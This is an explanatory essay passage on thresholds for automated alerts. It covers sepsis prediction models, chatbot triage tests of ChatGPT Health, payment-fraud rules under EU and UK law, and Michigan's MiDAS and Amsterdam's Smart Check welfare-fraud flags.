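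### Two sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics improve survival, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. Epic released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

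In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The model missed 1,709 of these (67%), although it sent alerts for 18% of patients, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. About 12% of patients with an alert therefore had sepsis, so an alert only about doubled the odds of sepsis.

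Epic disputed the study and replied that each health system sets its own threshold, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The Michigan researchers had used a threshold of 6, but another threshold would not have helped much because the scores ranked patients poorly. A patient with sepsis had a higher score than one without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two sides also counted sepsis cases differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

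A more basic fault was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a high score could reflect their suspicion. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before they ordered a blood culture. An alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion comes too late to be a lead and isn't independent enough to corroborate it.

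TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, had better results in studies published in 2022. Between April 2018 and March 2020 it screened 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals and flagged 6.7% of them, including 82% of the visits with sepsis. Only 2.1% of all visits involved sepsis, but about a quarter of the flagged visits did, so a flag multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 16. These results are not directly comparable with those for Epic's model, because the researchers defined sepsis differently and some of the patients TREWS flagged were already receiving antibiotics when the alert came.

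Clinicians' response to a TREWS alert matters as much as the alert's accuracy. A doctor or other senior clinician could open the alert, see the reasons for it and record whether they believed the patient had sepsis. They did so for 89% of flagged patients, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated. When they confirmed it within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than for patients whose alerts they dismissed or left alone. Some of that gap is probably because doctors confirm the obvious cases, which they would have treated quickly anyway. Mirugwe also cites lower mortality with TREWS, and credits the involvement of nurses and intensive care doctors in its design. That evidence comes from a non-randomised cohort study, so it cannot establish how many lives the alert saved.

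*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) reports that one hospital in the TREWS studies had previously used a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed list of criteria. The 20 clinicians interviewed for the paper had used TREWS for at least some months, and the researchers saw human–machine teaming as key to its adoption.

### The revised Epic model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital system can train on its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. To compare them, the researchers found the cutoff score at each site that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

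| Health system | Score that caught 60% | Patients with sepsis | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning before sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon | 29 | 6.4% | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 37 | 3.5% | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 35 | 1.8% | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The second version performed better than the first at every site, where the first version's flags were right only 7% to 14% of the time. But a score of 30 would be well above the alert threshold in Michigan and below it in Cleveland, even though each system had tuned the model to its own patients. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss most of its cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

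These figures may overstate the model's performance. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, and an alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders. They found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. They also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, and staff have to recognize their sepsis without help from the score.

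There is less evidence on whether patients do better. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) examined one health system that began showing Epic's scores to clinicians in August 2024. Over the next four months, 1.21% of patients died in hospital, compared with the 1.82% predicted by a model trained on earlier patients, and antibiotic use also fell. This is weak evidence that the scores helped, because the study relied on a prediction instead of a control group and fewer patients had sepsis in those months than before. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 studies of machine learning alerts measured results for patients or treatment. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert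 and about 60% without it.

### Alert fatigue

A hospital that fears missing sepsis will choose a low alert threshold, so more of its alerts will be false. Staff will learn this from experience and begin to ignore alerts, a habit called alert fatigue. Many alerts then go without the assessment that hospital policy requires.

The revised Epic model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis developing in the next 12 hours. At Yale's hospitals, the earlier model generated more than 140,000 alerts in the first ten months of 2023, and staff acknowledged 13% of them, according to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap*. AgileMD sells a competing product, which is a reason to treat the figure with caution. An unacknowledged alert may also concern a patient doctors were already treating.

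If a threshold flags 60% of cases and staff respond to 13% of alerts, true and false alike, they respond to about 8% of cases. If a stricter threshold flags only 40% of cases but staff respond to 80% of its alerts, they respond to 32% of cases. A hospital that judges the first threshold by the 60% of cases it flags is assuming that staff respond to every alert.

The TREWS records contain some direct evidence of the effect. Doctors were less likely to evaluate an alert in time if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, and on evening and night shifts they were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients who did have sepsis. Alert volumes can also rise when the threshold stays the same. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in Epic sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

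The simple loss model also assigns the same loss to every needless check, which is wrong when alerts cause fatigue. One needless alert takes a nurse a minute or two, but the hundredth that week makes her less likely to answer the next true one. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but a flagged patient was no more likely to have sepsis. They recommend that the bedside nurse quickly screen the patient before anyone takes further action. NEWS2 already includes this step for total scores of 1 to 4, when a nurse assesses the patient and may decide that no doctor is needed.

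### Testing ChatGPT Health

A person at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no nurse to screen the answer. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that gives health guidance, including advice on how soon to see a doctor. Two days later, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added results such as blood tests and vital signs. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether there was a practical obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included a misleading comment from friends or family, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". This produced 960 questions. For each, the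 chatbot had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

Three physicians, working separately from clinical guidelines, had assigned the correct levels and agreed closely. For half the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The main results come from the other half, which had a single right answer:

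- Of 64 responses to emergencies, 33 (52%) advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. This is under-triage, advice that is less urgent than it should be.
- Of 128 responses to cases that needed only monitoring at home, 83 (65%) advised seeing a doctor. This is over-triage. None sent the patient to the emergency department.
- The chatbot was right far more often in between, in 93% of cases that could wait weeks and 77% of those that needed a doctor within two days.

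The 52% under-triage rate comes from only two illnesses, each in two versions. A severe asthma attack accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounts for the rest. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's explanations listed a rising level of carbon dioxide as an early warning but then described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, none of its 128 responses under-triaged the patient. Including those responses would lower the rate from 52% to 17%, so the result depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

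Reassurance from friends or family shifted the advice in borderline cases, usually within the range the physicians accepted. The most troubling result concerns the banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. It appeared in all 16 responses to one such patient, but in none of the 16 when the same message also included normal test results, even though a normal blood test does not lower a person's risk of suicide.

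### Replies and later tests

OpenAI said at the launch that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues respond that people use it to decide whether to seek care regardless of the disclaimer. Their point is hard to dismiss, since OpenAI designed the product to recommend how urgently to follow up with a clinician.

A more technical reply came from Macquarie University in Sydney. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the original 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and changed how the question was asked and how the model had to answer.

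| Question and answer format | Under-triage in the four emergency cases | Accuracy on all 60 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, answer as a letter from A to D | 17% | 82% |
| Original wording, answer in free text | 35% | 81% |
| Rewritten as a patient would write, free text | 50% | 79% |
| Rewritten as a patient would write, answer as a letter | 21% | 84% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but under-triage of emergencies tripled between the first format and the third. Every under-triaged free-text answer was classified as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The advice in these answers was to be seen the same day, and often to go to the emergency department if, say, a blood sugar reading was high. Two of the six models acted as judges and assigned each conditional plan to one of the four levels. Their classifications differed on 11.5% of the free-text answers.

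The physician who reviewed a sample of answers also thought that the asthma case did not clearly require an emergency department. If that is right, most of the errors in the original study are disputes over the answer key. But three other physicians had reached the opposite view. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the models directly, without the ChatGPT Health product, so their results weaken the 52% figure but do not show that the product is safe. Both studies agree on the asthma case without measurements. In every format, most of the newer models' answers did not send the patient to the emergency department, and neither did 15 of ChatGPT Health's 16 answers.

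Later tests found lower rates of under-triage, though not on the same cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) put questions about breathing problems to three chatbots:

| Chatbot | Under-triage, all cases | Under-triage, high-risk cases | Over-triage, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% | 6.7% |
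| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% | 7.3% |

All three did worse on the cases where a mistake mattered most. In *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026), under-triage ranged from 10% for ChatGPT to 22% for the Chinese chatbot Doubao, and over-triage from 8% to 11%. Averages also depend on the mix of cases. Six models scored 89% in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), but half the cases needed an emergency department, so a program that sent everyone to one would have scored 50%.

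Tests on written cases cannot measure what patients do with the advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), a review of tools in use with real patients, found under-triage of 2% to 17% and over-triage of 8% to 29%. None of the studies it reviewed reported serious harm from the AI's advice. In one of them, 53% of the people the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. It is unknown whether they were wrong not to go, but advice is not always followed outside hospitals either.

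### Comparing the two errors

Ramaswamy and colleagues regard under-triage as worse than over-triage because a person with ketoacidosis who waits two days may die, while a person with a sore throat who sees a doctor loses a morning and perhaps some money. How much worse it must be to justify accepting more over-triage depends on how many people could be under-triaged and how many could be over-triaged.

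Suppose that of every 1,000 people who ask a chatbot for advice, ten have an emergency and 700 could safely stay at home. These numbers are invented, but emergencies are surely much rarer. At ChatGPT Health's error rates, about five people with emergencies would be told to wait, and about 450 people would see a doctor needlessly. The two errors would do equal total harm if a delayed emergency were about 88 times as bad as a needless appointment. If the chatbot under-triaged only 17% of emergencies, the ratio would be about 260. Many people would consider a delayed emergency worse than either ratio implies, at least where the delay could be fatal. But the 450 needless appointments would also take up time that doctors need for sick people, and users would soon learn to ignore a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department.

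More information can reduce both over-triage and under-triage, but in the Mount Sinai test it helped only with over-triage. Adding measurements reduced over-triage of the mildest cases from 95% to 34%. Under-triage of emergencies was 56% with measurements and 47% without, a difference that could be due to chance. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records*, 2026). The Mount Sinai results suggest that shared records are more likely to spare healthy people an unnecessary visit than to help catch an emergency.

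A chatbot can also check a case easily by asking the patient a question. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' tests, 37% of the free-text answers included a question to the patient, and 60% made the urgency depend on a fact the model did not have. The original test forbade such questions, and the Australian one scored the first answer as final. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test with scripted replies, in which the model is given the blood sugar reading or told that the inhaler has failed, and only the advice it gives afterward is scored.

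## Payment fraud: approve, challenge, delay or block

Online shops and banks also ask customers whether a suspicious payment is theirs before acting on it. Most of the losses are financial, so a shop can calculate its thresholds more exactly than a hospital can.

When someone enters card details for an online order, a fraud model compares the order with the cardholder's usual spending, the device, the location and known patterns of fraud, and gives it a score before the payment goes through. Analysts can convert the score to a probability of fraud, *p*, using past payments that cardholders later disputed. The shop can then approve the payment, refuse it, or issue a challenge, which is an extra identity check such as a confirmation in the cardholder's banking app.

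### A worked example

The shop earns €20 on the order if the buyer is genuine and loses €200 if the buyer is a thief. A challenge stops 90% of fraudulent payments, but 5% of genuine buyers give up when challenged. If *p* is the probability that the buyer is a thief, approving earns 20(1 − *p*) − 200*p* on average. Challenging keeps 95% of the profit and lets through 10% of the fraud, so it earns 19(1 − *p*) − 20*p*. Refusing earns nothing.

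| Response | Expected result (€) | If *p* is 0.1% | If *p* is 5% | If *p* is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 20 − 220*p* | 19.78 | 9.00 | −112.00 |
| Challenge | 19 − 39*p* | 18.96 | 17.05 | −4.40 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Approving an order is best when the probability that the buyer is a thief, *p*, is at most 1/181, or about 0.6%. Challenging is best from there to 19/39, or about 49%, and refusing is best above that. A shop that can't challenge buyers should refuse once *p* reaches 1/11, or about 9%. It would turn away every buyer with a 20% chance of being a thief, although four in five of them are genuine. Challenging these buyers instead would earn the shop an average of €11.20 per order.

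If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the score must multiply the odds of fraud by about 5.5 to justify a challenge and by about 950 to justify a refusal. Few scores raise the odds by a factor of 950, so a shop with these losses should refuse very few payments outright.

The upper threshold depends heavily on how well the challenge works. If the challenge stopped only half of fraudulent payments, the shop should challenge from 1% to 16% and refuse above that. A challenge also fails when a fraudster has tricked the cardholder into making the payment, because the real cardholder passes the identity check.

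The shop's best choice also depends on who pays for mistakes. If the cardholder's bank bore the loss whenever a thief got past a challenge, the shop would earn 19(1 − *p*) from challenging. That is never negative, so the shop would never refuse a payment, however suspicious. The calculation leaves out the genuine buyer, who may urgently need the goods that the shop refuses to sell.

Refusals also make the model harder to check. A shop eventually learns whether an approved payment was fraudulent, usually when the cardholder complains, but it never learns this about a refused payment. It can estimate how often it refuses genuine buyers by approving a small random sample of the payments it would normally refuse and accepting the losses.

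### Skipping the check in the EU

In the EU, payment service providers (banks and other companies that handle payments) must normally apply strong customer authentication, which requires the payer to give two proofs of different kinds, such as a password and possession of a phone. A shop therefore cannot decide on its own to skip this challenge.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) contains an exemption for payments that pass a "transaction risk analysis". The provider must combine several factors, including the customer's past spending and the locations of payer and payee, into a risk score for each payment. Its analysis must also find none of six warning signs, among them abnormal spending, malware and a known fraud scenario. Even then, the provider may skip authentication only up to an amount that depends on its own fraud rate:

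| Largest payment without authentication | Highest fraud rate allowed, cards | Highest fraud rate allowed, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Whether a provider may skip authentication depends on its fraud rate as well as on the evidence about the payment. A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05% may skip authentication on a €240 payment, but one with a rate of 0.07% must authenticate the same payment even if its model gives the same score. This rule relies on results from live payments, whereas the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a drug dog's certification without records of its performance in the field.

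The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type over 90 days. Under the regulation's chapter on *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, money that the provider later recovers still counts as fraud, and the figures must be audited. *PSD2 risk and reward* (2017), a commentary on the draft rules by the payments consultancy Consult Hyperion, adds that a provider loses the exemption after exceeding its limit for two consecutive quarters, and that a provider could have many small frauds and still qualify because the rate measures value.

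Because the rate also covers authenticated payments, it can hide a high fraud rate among exempt ones. Suppose a provider authenticates 80% of its card payments by value, with a fraud rate of 0.02%, and exempts the other 20%, with a rate of 0.3%. The overall rate is 0.076%, which is low enough to exempt payments of up to €100. A provider can also reduce its rate by refusing more payments, since the formula doesn't count genuine customers turned away. The rate helps limit carelessness, but a provider still needs to measure the accuracy of its score separately.

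### What the new EU law would change

The EU is close to adopting a Payment Services Regulation. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force.

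The agreed text (Council of the EU, 2026) gives the European Banking Authority a year from the regulation's entry into force to draft new standards, and does not itself set new fraud rates or amounts. The standards may base exemptions on the level of fraud risk, the amount or recurrence of the payment, the payment channel, and whether the payer is a consumer. The authority must also specify how to calculate fraud rates and how to divide fraud between the payer's and the payee's providers. At present, the authority has confirmed, only the provider that uses the exemption needs a low enough fraud rate.

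The text is more definite about who pays. A customer would bear no loss from an unauthorised payment if either provider had skipped authentication under an exemption. If the payee's provider had skipped it, that provider would have to compensate the payer's provider. Both providers would have to monitor transactions, and the payer's provider would owe a refund unless it could show that both had done so. These rules would make the companies that choose the threshold pay for missed fraud, but would do much less for customers whose genuine payments those companies refuse.

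### Delaying a suspicious transfer

In authorised push payment fraud, a fraudster persuades customers to send money themselves, perhaps by posing as their bank, so checking the customer's identity doesn't help. The bank needs time to ask the customer what the payment is for, and British law used to give it very little. *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (Evans and Patel, 2024) explains that a bank could warn its customer but ultimately had to carry out a valid instruction. The money normally had to arrive by the end of the next business day.

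Since 30 October 2024, a bank may delay a payment if, by the end of the business day after it receives the order, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by somebody other than the payer. The bank must also need more time to make enquiries with the customer or a relevant third party, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). FIN.'s *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) reports that the delay can last no longer than necessary, and at most three further business days. If a customer orders a transfer on Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds and until the end of Friday to decide whether to make the payment. It must tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges.

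An invented example shows the value of a delay. Suppose a customer orders a £5,000 transfer. Sending it to a fraudster loses the full amount, refusing a genuine transfer loses £500, and delaying a genuine one loses £20. A phone call during the delay stops half of the frauds. To minimise expected loss, the bank should send the money at once if the probability of fraud is below 0.8%, delay it between 0.8% and 16%, and refuse it above 16%. Without the option to delay, it should refuse above 9%.

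"Reasonable grounds to suspect" sets no numerical threshold, and the British power is optional. The EU text is stricter about both when a bank must act and what evidence it needs. A payer's bank with "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud would have to suspend the payment. If it did not, the customer would bear no loss unless the customer had acted fraudulently. Neither an unusual payment order nor a mismatch between the payee's name and account number would be a sufficient reason by itself. The bank would therefore need more than a model that detects departures from a customer's habits, since legitimate payments, such as those for a house or a funeral, can also be unusual.

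Instant transfers don't leave the bank time to phone the payer. It would have to notify the payer of a refusal within 10 seconds of receiving the order, and it would have no duty to ask the payer for information. In the invented example, the bank would refuse payments with a 9% to 16% probability of fraud instead of delaying them, and would send those between 0.8% and 9% without a check.

The EU text also includes a delay that requires no suspicion. Customers could set their own spending limits, and an increase made by app or phone would take effect after four hours by default. The Portugal Brief notes that customers could shorten or switch off this delay, but that the change would be subject to the same delay. A fraudster on the phone therefore could not persuade someone to raise the limit and empty an account immediately.

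### Refusing a refund

After a fraud, the bank must decide whether the customer was a victim, careless, or part of the scheme. *Payment services* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026) describes a Polish customer who was selling something online and followed a link to a copy of her bank's website. A thief used her login details to take about €700. The bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent.

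The court ruled in October 2026 that the bank had to refund her first. A bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day if the customer reports it without undue delay. The only exception is when the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the national authority. The bank can later reclaim the money if it proves gross negligence or intent. So the bank, which can absorb a €700 loss more easily than most customers, bears the loss while the facts are uncertain. Having to report its suspicion also discourages the bank from accusing a customer based on a score it could not defend.

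The new regulation would extend refunds to customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank. After receiving the customer's notice and the police report, the bank would have 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal. To refuse, it would have to prove fraud or gross negligence by the customer, and ask for the customer's account of events before reaching that conclusion. A customer's failure to reply would not be enough to prove either.

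### Secret reports and closed accounts

Banks must also report suspicious transactions to the authorities, in what Britain and the United States call suspicious activity reports. Suspicion is enough to file one, which is reasonable because the report serves only as a lead. The bank may be forbidden to tell the customer about the report. Secrecy makes sense because a money launderer who knows about a report can move the money or destroy records. But it also rules out the easiest check, which is to ask the customer for the invoice or contract behind a payment.

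Under the EU text, a payee's bank that had objectively justified reasons to suspect an incoming payment could return it to the payer's bank, and would have to do so if the reasons were "clear and incontrovertible". A fraud score alone could not meet the second standard. The payer would learn, within the limits of the secrecy rules, that fraud prevention measures had stopped the payment. The article on returned payments does not require either bank to tell the payee, who may be an honest seller waiting for the money.

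Closing an account is more severe than stopping a payment, because the customer may be unable to receive wages or pay rent. The risk of acting on weak evidence grows when banks share warnings, which the EU text would require when they have objectively justified reasons for suspicion. Under that text, a bank could not end a customer's contract, or turn away a new customer, solely on another bank's information "without having assessed that information". This requires less than corroboration, since the second bank could comply by reading the first bank's alert and agreeing with it.

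In Britain, providers closing an account must give 90 days' notice instead of two months' and a sufficiently detailed and specific explanation, for open-ended contracts that customers enter into from 28 April 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). The longer notice gives a wrongly suspected customer more time to complain or find another bank. The explanation helps to correct a mistake only if it identifies the payments that raised the suspicion, and secrecy rules are most likely to cover those details.

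A bank will also find it hard to learn how many of its closures were wrong. It has no equivalent of a biopsy result to check its decision against, because it no longer sees what the customer does once the account is closed. Some customers complain and win, but others open an account elsewhere and never contest the decision. The bank can't detect these mistakes from its fraud losses either, because closing an honest customer's account does not increase them.

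## Welfare fraud flags in Michigan and Amsterdam

Like banks, benefit agencies can fail to notice their mistakes because many people they wrongly accuse never appeal. Michigan learned how often it had been wrong only after it reopened more than 60,000 fraud cases.

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to check benefit claims against wage records. The program followed fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees, and a federal judge later described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Agencies now use trained models to produce similar flags. More accurate flags would have spared some people in Michigan, but they could not have shown whether a claimant had lied on purpose, and the agency punished people as if its flags did show this.

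### From mismatch to seized wages

The judge set out the steps in a December 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

| Step | What happened | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | MiDAS found a mismatch between an employer's wage records and a claim | The mismatch |
| Questionnaire | MiDAS sent multiple-choice questions, with 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper | The answers, if any |
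| Finding | A late or missing reply, or certain answers, counted as intentional fraud | None |
| Notices | MiDAS demanded the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times as much, with 30 days to appeal | None, unless the claimant appealed |
| Demand letter | After 30 days MiDAS demanded the money again, with interest | None |
| Collection | The agency took tax refunds, then part of the person's wages | None |

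The responses became more severe at each step, but after the questionnaire the agency learned nothing new unless the claimant appealed.

The agency created some mismatches itself. When it had only an employer's wage total for a quarter, it could spread the wages evenly over the 13 weeks. A woman who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight would then appear to have been working for $500 a week while she claimed.

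The questionnaire could have corrected this, but the agency treated not replying as an admission. Many people had stopped claiming months earlier and no longer opened their online accounts, and the form did not warn them that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding. Not replying is strong evidence of fraud only if guilty people are much less likely to reply than innocent people. If, hypothetically, 75% of guilty people and 60% of innocent people failed to reply, the likelihood ratio would be 1.25, which would barely change the odds of fraud.

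Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no means of assessing. Replying did not always help claimants, because some multiple-choice answers produced a finding of intentional fraud even when the claimant also stated that she had not meant to give false information.

The agency could have responded more mildly by asking the employer for weekly wages, telephoning the claimant, or recovering an overpayment without adding a fraud penalty. Its consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review. Even under that plan, examiners would have needed a manager's approval to overrule the software but not to accept its decision. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because doing so seemed too punitive.

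The agency's system required claimants to disprove accusations they might not have seen. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had stopped claiming benefits in 2013, did not answer a questionnaire posted to her online account in 2014. A year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting some of its email alerts because she was no longer claiming. A wrongly accused claimant in her position could lose five times the disputed benefits, while the state would lose only the benefits if it did not pursue a real fraud. If only money counts, the formula for a single threshold gives 5/6, so the agency should have been at least 83% sure of fraud. The value of deterring fraud would lower that figure, and the harm of debt and bankruptcy would raise it.

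### What the state's reviews found

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and began reviewing old cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the first results of the review, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reported the final ones.

| Review | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
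|---|---|---|
| First results, computer decisions | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final results, computer decisions | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final results, computer flags that went to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In the final count, about 15% of the computer's fraud findings stood. Most people whose findings the agency reversed had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. A mismatch was therefore a reasonable lead for finding overpayments but poor evidence of a crime.

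By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 6,872 findings in cases with some staff involvement, and 72% of those had depended on averaged wages, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Reviewers overturned such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do. The review had moved the burden of proof to the agency, so the reversal rate measures how often the evidence was too weak for a penalty, not how many claimants were innocent.

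Fraud findings held up more often when an investigator handled the case, but almost half still did not. Staff could use the same logic trees as the software, so a human name on a file did not guarantee corroboration. The file of Kristen Mendyk, another claimant in the federal case, did not reliably show who had made the decision. A witness for the agency testified that an examiner had made the findings against her, but the records marked them "batch", the label for automatic steps. The changes also took only seconds and were made between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

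Appeals would have been a poor substitute for the review. Michigan's Auditor General found that only 8% of fraud findings were upheld on appeal, according to Michigan Public (2016). But people with good cases are more likely to appeal, and many of those accused had never received a notice. The final review covered 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed, while appeals had resolved only 4,955.

### The courts and the settlement

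Federal officials told the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency in September 2015 that an automated system was not allowed to determine fraud, and that claimants must first have a chance to rebut an allegation. The agency's director replied that staff had searched the rules and found no such limit, as the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounted in a 2021 opinion. To end one federal lawsuit, the agency agreed to have trained staff review every potential fraud case and to delay collection during appeals, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

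Claimants who sought compensation had mixed results. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that people had a clearly established right to a hearing before the state took their benefits or tax refunds. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the same court gave two agency supervisors immunity from the claims of Cahoo and three others. By then the evidence showed that these four had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency accused them, and that it had sent notices months or years before it took any money. The majority held only that no earlier case had clearly ruled out the agency's forms, without deciding whether they were constitutional.

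The state courts were more generous. Grant Bauserman protested a $19,910 demand on time, but the agency still seized his tax refund. It later declared its findings void and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people in his position could sue the state for damages under its constitution. The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

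According to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), about 40,000 people had been accused of fraud, but only those who had paid money or lost tax refunds without a chance to give their side could claim a share of the $20 million settlement. Bridge Michigan put their number at more than 3,000, so the average share was below $6,700 before legal fees. The agency separately refunded more than $20.8 million after its review.

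Workers still complained of premature collection after the automatic fraud findings were switched off. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Court gives preliminary approval to pandemic-era class action settlement* (2024), workers in another class action said that the agency had ordered them to repay pandemic benefits before resolving their appeals, and the state agreed to seek $55 million for a settlement.

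### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam gave its software a much smaller role. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which tax officials, relying partly on an algorithm's risk profiles, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Amsterdam wanted its tool, Smart Check, to select new welfare applications for investigation, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find more errors among them.

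The city gave its code and test results to journalists from MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, who published a joint investigation in June 2025. The magazine's article is available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the technical analysis is available from Lighthouse Reports as *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

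Smart Check scored applications using 15 characteristics of the applicant, including assets, number of registered addresses and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. Developers trained the model, an explainable boosting machine, on about 3,400 past investigations. This type of model lets staff see how each characteristic raised or lowered the score. The model labelled applications that scored above 0.56 as worth investigating.

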